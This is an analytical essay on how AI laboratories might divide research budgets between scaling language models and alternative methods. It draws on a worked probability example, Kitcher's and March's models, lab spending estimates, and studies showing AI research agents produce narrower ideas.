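Suppose a laboratory can work on two methods. Method A has a 0.6 probability of being viable, meaning that it could reach AGI with enough effort, and method B has a 0.2 probability. Whether one is viable has no bearing on the other. A viable method that receives a share *s* of the budget succeeds with this probability:

*P(success if viable) = 1 − e^(−3s)*

This formula gives diminishing returns. The first tenth of the budget raises a viable method's chance of success from zero to 26 per cent, while the last tenth raises it only from 93 to 95.

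If the laboratory spends everything on A, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. If it moves a fifth of the budget to B, the chance that A succeeds falls to 0.55, and the chance that B succeeds rises from zero to 0.09. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (0.45 × 0.91), or 0.59, and no other split does better.

Now suppose that progress on A stalls for a year, and that such stalls occur in half of all years if a method is viable and in 90 per cent of years if it is not. Before the stall, the probability that A was viable and would stall was 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. The probability that it was not viable and would stall was 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. The director should now put A's chance of being viable at 0.30 / 0.66, or about 0.45. The table gives the chance of success for several ways of splitting the budget. Its last column also assumes, as discussed below, that a method needs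 at least 75 per cent of the budget to work at all.

| Split between A and B | Before the stall | After the stall | After the stall, with a 75% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 57.0% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| 90/10 | 58.3% | 45.4% | 42.4% |
| 80/20 | 58.7% | 46.6% | 41.3% |
| 70/30 | 58.3% | 47.0% | 0% |
| 50/50 | 54.9% | 45.4% | 0% |
| 0/100 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

The stall makes A much less promising, yet the best split moves only from 80/20 to about 70/30. A laboratory that ignored the stall and stayed at 80/20 would lose less than half a percentage point, so it should keep that split if moving people and rewriting software would set it back more than that. A laboratory spending nothing on B has more to gain, because moving the first tenth of its budget to B adds about two points. In this example, the sensible response to one bad year is to make sure that some alternative exists. A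 would have to stall four years in a row before B should get more than half the money.

A good year changes the estimate of a method's viability much more than a bad one, because an unviable method makes progress in only one year in ten. If A stalls and then has a good year, its chance of being viable rises to 0.81 and the best split is 97/3. OpenAI's pretraining similarly stalled in 2024 and sped up in 2026.

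LeCun could fairly object to the one-in-ten figure, because an unviable method can also produce years of progress before it stalls. But if an unviable method advanced nearly as often as a viable one, it would also stall nearly as rarely, and the disappointing models of 2024 would have been almost no evidence against scaling. A critic who treats stalls as strong evidence against a method must therefore accept that progress counts in its favour.

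### When a method needs most of the budget

The advice reverses if one assumption changes, as in the last column of the table, and a method achieves nothing with less than 75 per cent of the budget. A 70/30 split is then certain to fail, and even an 80/20 split is worse than spending everything on A, because the fifth that goes to B is wasted. The director should spend everything on A until its prospects fall below B's and then move the whole budget to B at once, rather than make small adjustments after each bad year.

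In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) considered both cases for a community of scientists. In the first, returns diminish from the start, as in the worked example. In the second, extra people achieve little until a method has a critical mass, after which progress speeds up and then levels off. In that case, if less than half the workforce can bring a method to the point where progress levels off, the community should fully staff both methods. If even the whole workforce is barely enough, it should concentrate on the more promising method. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how close the two methods' prospects are.

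Two directors can therefore agree on every probability and still choose opposite strategies, if they disagree about the minimum effort a method needs. This may explain some of the disagreement between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brockman said OpenAI dropped Sora because it could not sustain two lines of research, which is a claim about that minimum.

The minimum seems to be low for discovering a method and high for developing it into a leading product. Google Brain trained the first transformers on a single machine with eight chips, and the largest took three and a half days. DeepSeek's reasoning training was also cheap. But a leading general model now takes 100,000 chips or more. This favours testing many methods on a small scale and taking only one or two to full size, much as Nelson advised. The policy fails for a method that works well only at full size, since a small test will reject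 it. For instance, GPT-3 was much better than smaller models at learning from examples in its input.

A growing budget also makes a fixed minimum easier to meet. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A method that needed 75 per cent of the 2024 budget would need only 42 per cent of the 2025 one, so OpenAI could have paid for two such methods. If money still had the same effect as in the worked example, a 58/42 split after the stall would give a 54 per cent chance of success, compared with 45 per cent for spending everything on A. But if customers compare each new model with the best one available, the minimum rises whenever a competitor trains a larger model.

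### What the laboratories report

Laboratories publish very little about how they divide their effort. Hassabis described an even split between scaling and innovation only informally, telling Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, before Kavukcuoglu took over, that "effectively you can think of" the effort in this way. He did not say whether he meant people, money or chips.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives better figures for how much laboratories spend on the final training runs of the models they release. It estimates this spending for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they went public.

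| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates are rough. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The analysts also had to guess how many years one of the research costs covered.

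The 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing that might be counted as exploration includes trial runs for the next large model, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released, as well as basic research. A company could spend its whole budget on method A and report the same figures. The figures show that finding out how to scale a model costs far more than the final run, but they don't show how much OpenAI spent on alternatives to language models.

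More recent accounts have the same gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and its own use of Claude. The company runs all its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them.

Hassabis's figure of a half and Epoch AI's figure of a tenth therefore measure different things, and neither shows what share of a laboratory's budget would still be useful if language models turned out not to lead to general intelligence.

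### Rivals, investors and staff

Unlike the laboratory in the worked example, a real one has competitors, investors and employees with particular skills. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described how these can distort a choice between methods. He used "exploitation" for refining what an organisation already does and "exploration" for trying something new. An organisation that only explores has many half-developed ideas and is good at none of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

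March thought organisations tend to drift towards exploitation, because its results come sooner and are easier to trace to a decision. Organisations also get better at whatever they do most. Suppose experts could score 60 with method A and 100 with method B, but a laboratory's staff have mastered 90 per cent of A and only 30 per cent of B. In their tests, A will score 54 and B will score 30. The director will give A more money, the staff will get better at it, and its lead will be larger in the next test.

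Competition can push a laboratory towards unusual methods or away from them. In March's model, each organisation's performance varies around an average. With a single rival, only the average affects its chance of coming first. As the number of rivals grows, an unusual method becomes more attractive even if its average results are worse, because the winner among many competitors will probably be one with an exceptional result. An unusual method therefore suits a new company such as Ineffable, which would have little hope of beating OpenAI at language models.

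An organisation that mainly wants to avoid coming last should instead reduce its risks. The large laboratories may fit this description better. Their customers can change models within days, and Google lost senior researchers after only a few months behind at coding. A laboratory in that position has a reason to use the same method as its competitors even if it has less confidence in the method than they do, because if the method fails, they will fail too.

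Investors with stakes in several laboratories, such as Alphabet, have less need for each one to hedge, so they have reason to prefer that each concentrate its effort. Employees can't spread their careers across laboratories in the same way, and a researcher who has spent ten years on one method has a lot to lose if the laboratory drops it.

New staff can help an organisation keep learning. March simulated 50 people who learned from their organisation's shared beliefs while the organisation learned from its best-informed members. When the outside world kept changing and nobody left, everyone came to agree, learning stopped, and the shared beliefs eventually became no better than chance. When a tenth of the staff left in each period, the beliefs stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some disagreed with the consensus and were right.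 March warned that the benefit shrinks if an organisation hires people who already agree with it. AI laboratories recruit heavily from one another, so their high turnover may bring in fewer new ideas than it would in his model.

### What suits the field

A division of effort that is right for one laboratory can be wrong for the field. Kitcher imagined a community of chemists with two ways to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agreed that one method was more promising and used it, but the other was the one that would have worked, so they never found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if some had used the less promising method.

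Kitcher suggested that ambition could keep researchers from all choosing the most promising method. If the first to find a molecule's structure wins a prize, a chemist may prefer a less promising method with fewer competitors. When each method needs only a few people to reach most of its chance of success, prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to those chances. If method A has a 0.6 chance and method B has a 0.2 chance, about three quarters of them would choose A.

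The correction is much weaker when methods need a lot of effort. With the returns in the worked example, about 98 per cent of prize-seekers would choose A, although the community would do best if 68 per cent did. This uses Kitcher's simplifying assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed. If the other method needs a critical mass of researchers, nobody gains by being the only one to leave A. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole team to the other method. LeCun and Silver each did something similar by building a company around a method.

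Kitcher admitted that real scientists know the odds less well than the scientists in his model do. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project at the University of Pennsylvania, replaces the known odds with an unmapped landscape of possible approaches, where scientists learn how good an approach is by trying it. This is closer to the position of someone considering world models in 2026.

Economists disagree about whether competition produces too much research or too little. Scherer notes that society usually gains more from an invention than the inventor does, so companies try fewer approaches than would be best for everyone. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that competitors may duplicate too much of one another's work. Both can happen at once in AI, with too many companies training similar language models and too few trying anything else.

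The available chips can also favour one method over another. In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades, until graphics cards happened to suit them. One of Hooker's more recent examples is the capsule network, a design that Hinton promoted for tracking how the parts of an object fit together. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that laboratories use for AI, which specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers.

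A director who compares methods on the laboratory's own chips is partly measuring how well each method suits those chips. Laboratories order chips years in advance, so the method they favour today affects which methods they can test efficiently later. This is a reason to tolerate slow early results from a new method, but not to assume that every slow method will eventually prove better.

In "A Narrowing of AI Research?" (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI preprints and found that their variety had stopped growing in the preceding years. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power.

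Their study predates ChatGPT, and the money companies have since put into language models has probably narrowed the field further. But narrowness alone doesn't show that the field has made a mistake. If A deserves 97 per cent of the effort, as it did in the worked example after a stall and a good year, a well-run field will look very narrow. Klinger and his colleagues worried that the narrowing was premature. To judge whether it was, a funder also needs an estimate of what the neglected methods could achieve.

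### When agents choose the experiments

AI agents already propose and run some of Google DeepMind's experiments, so their habits could affect how widely a laboratory searches. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested five agent designs and five language models. They gave the agents sets of five related papers from 155 research areas and collected 219,655 ideas for new research. To measure breadth, they represented each idea's meaning as numbers and calculated the average distance between ideas in the same area. That distance was 0.554 for the agents' ideas, 7.5 per cent lower than the 0.599 for papers by people.

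The agents had been told to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas unlike anything seen before. About 90 per cent of the ideas used a method absent from the five starting papers, but only about 10 per cent addressed a new question. An agent that starts from papers on language models may therefore suggest many ways to improve them but seldom suggest using something else.

Using several different models would help only a little. Ideas from different language models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with people. A stronger model would not necessarily do better. Four of the five models were small, and GPT-5.4, the most capable, had the largest gap, at about 11 per cent.

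The study compares ideas with finished papers and didn't test whether the narrower ideas led to worse results. Some of the gap may come from its design, because an idea that blends five papers will tend to fall somewhere in the middle of them. Agents also work fast, and a laboratory that can try ten times as many ideas may explore a wider range than before, even if the ideas are a little more alike. The risk is greater if agents take over the choice of experiments from people, since a laboratory's spending on alternatives could then shrink without anyone deciding to cut it.

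Some of this narrowness comes from the rules that people give the agents. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent spend about ten weeks improving the design of an image-recognition network. It ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, and kept a change only if it beat the best result so far. One early idea produced about 80 per cent of the improvement on one of the tests, and dozens of later ideas brought little gain. The agent preferred small, safe changes, which Safdar and Saadeldin attribute mainly to the rule for keeping changes. Under that rule, an agent discards any idea that makes the network worse at first, even if two more changes would have made it much better.

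This was one run on one problem, so it can't show how common the pattern is. But the rule is easy to change. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest letting the agent follow several designs at once and reserving part of its budget for bold ideas, but they haven't tested either yet.
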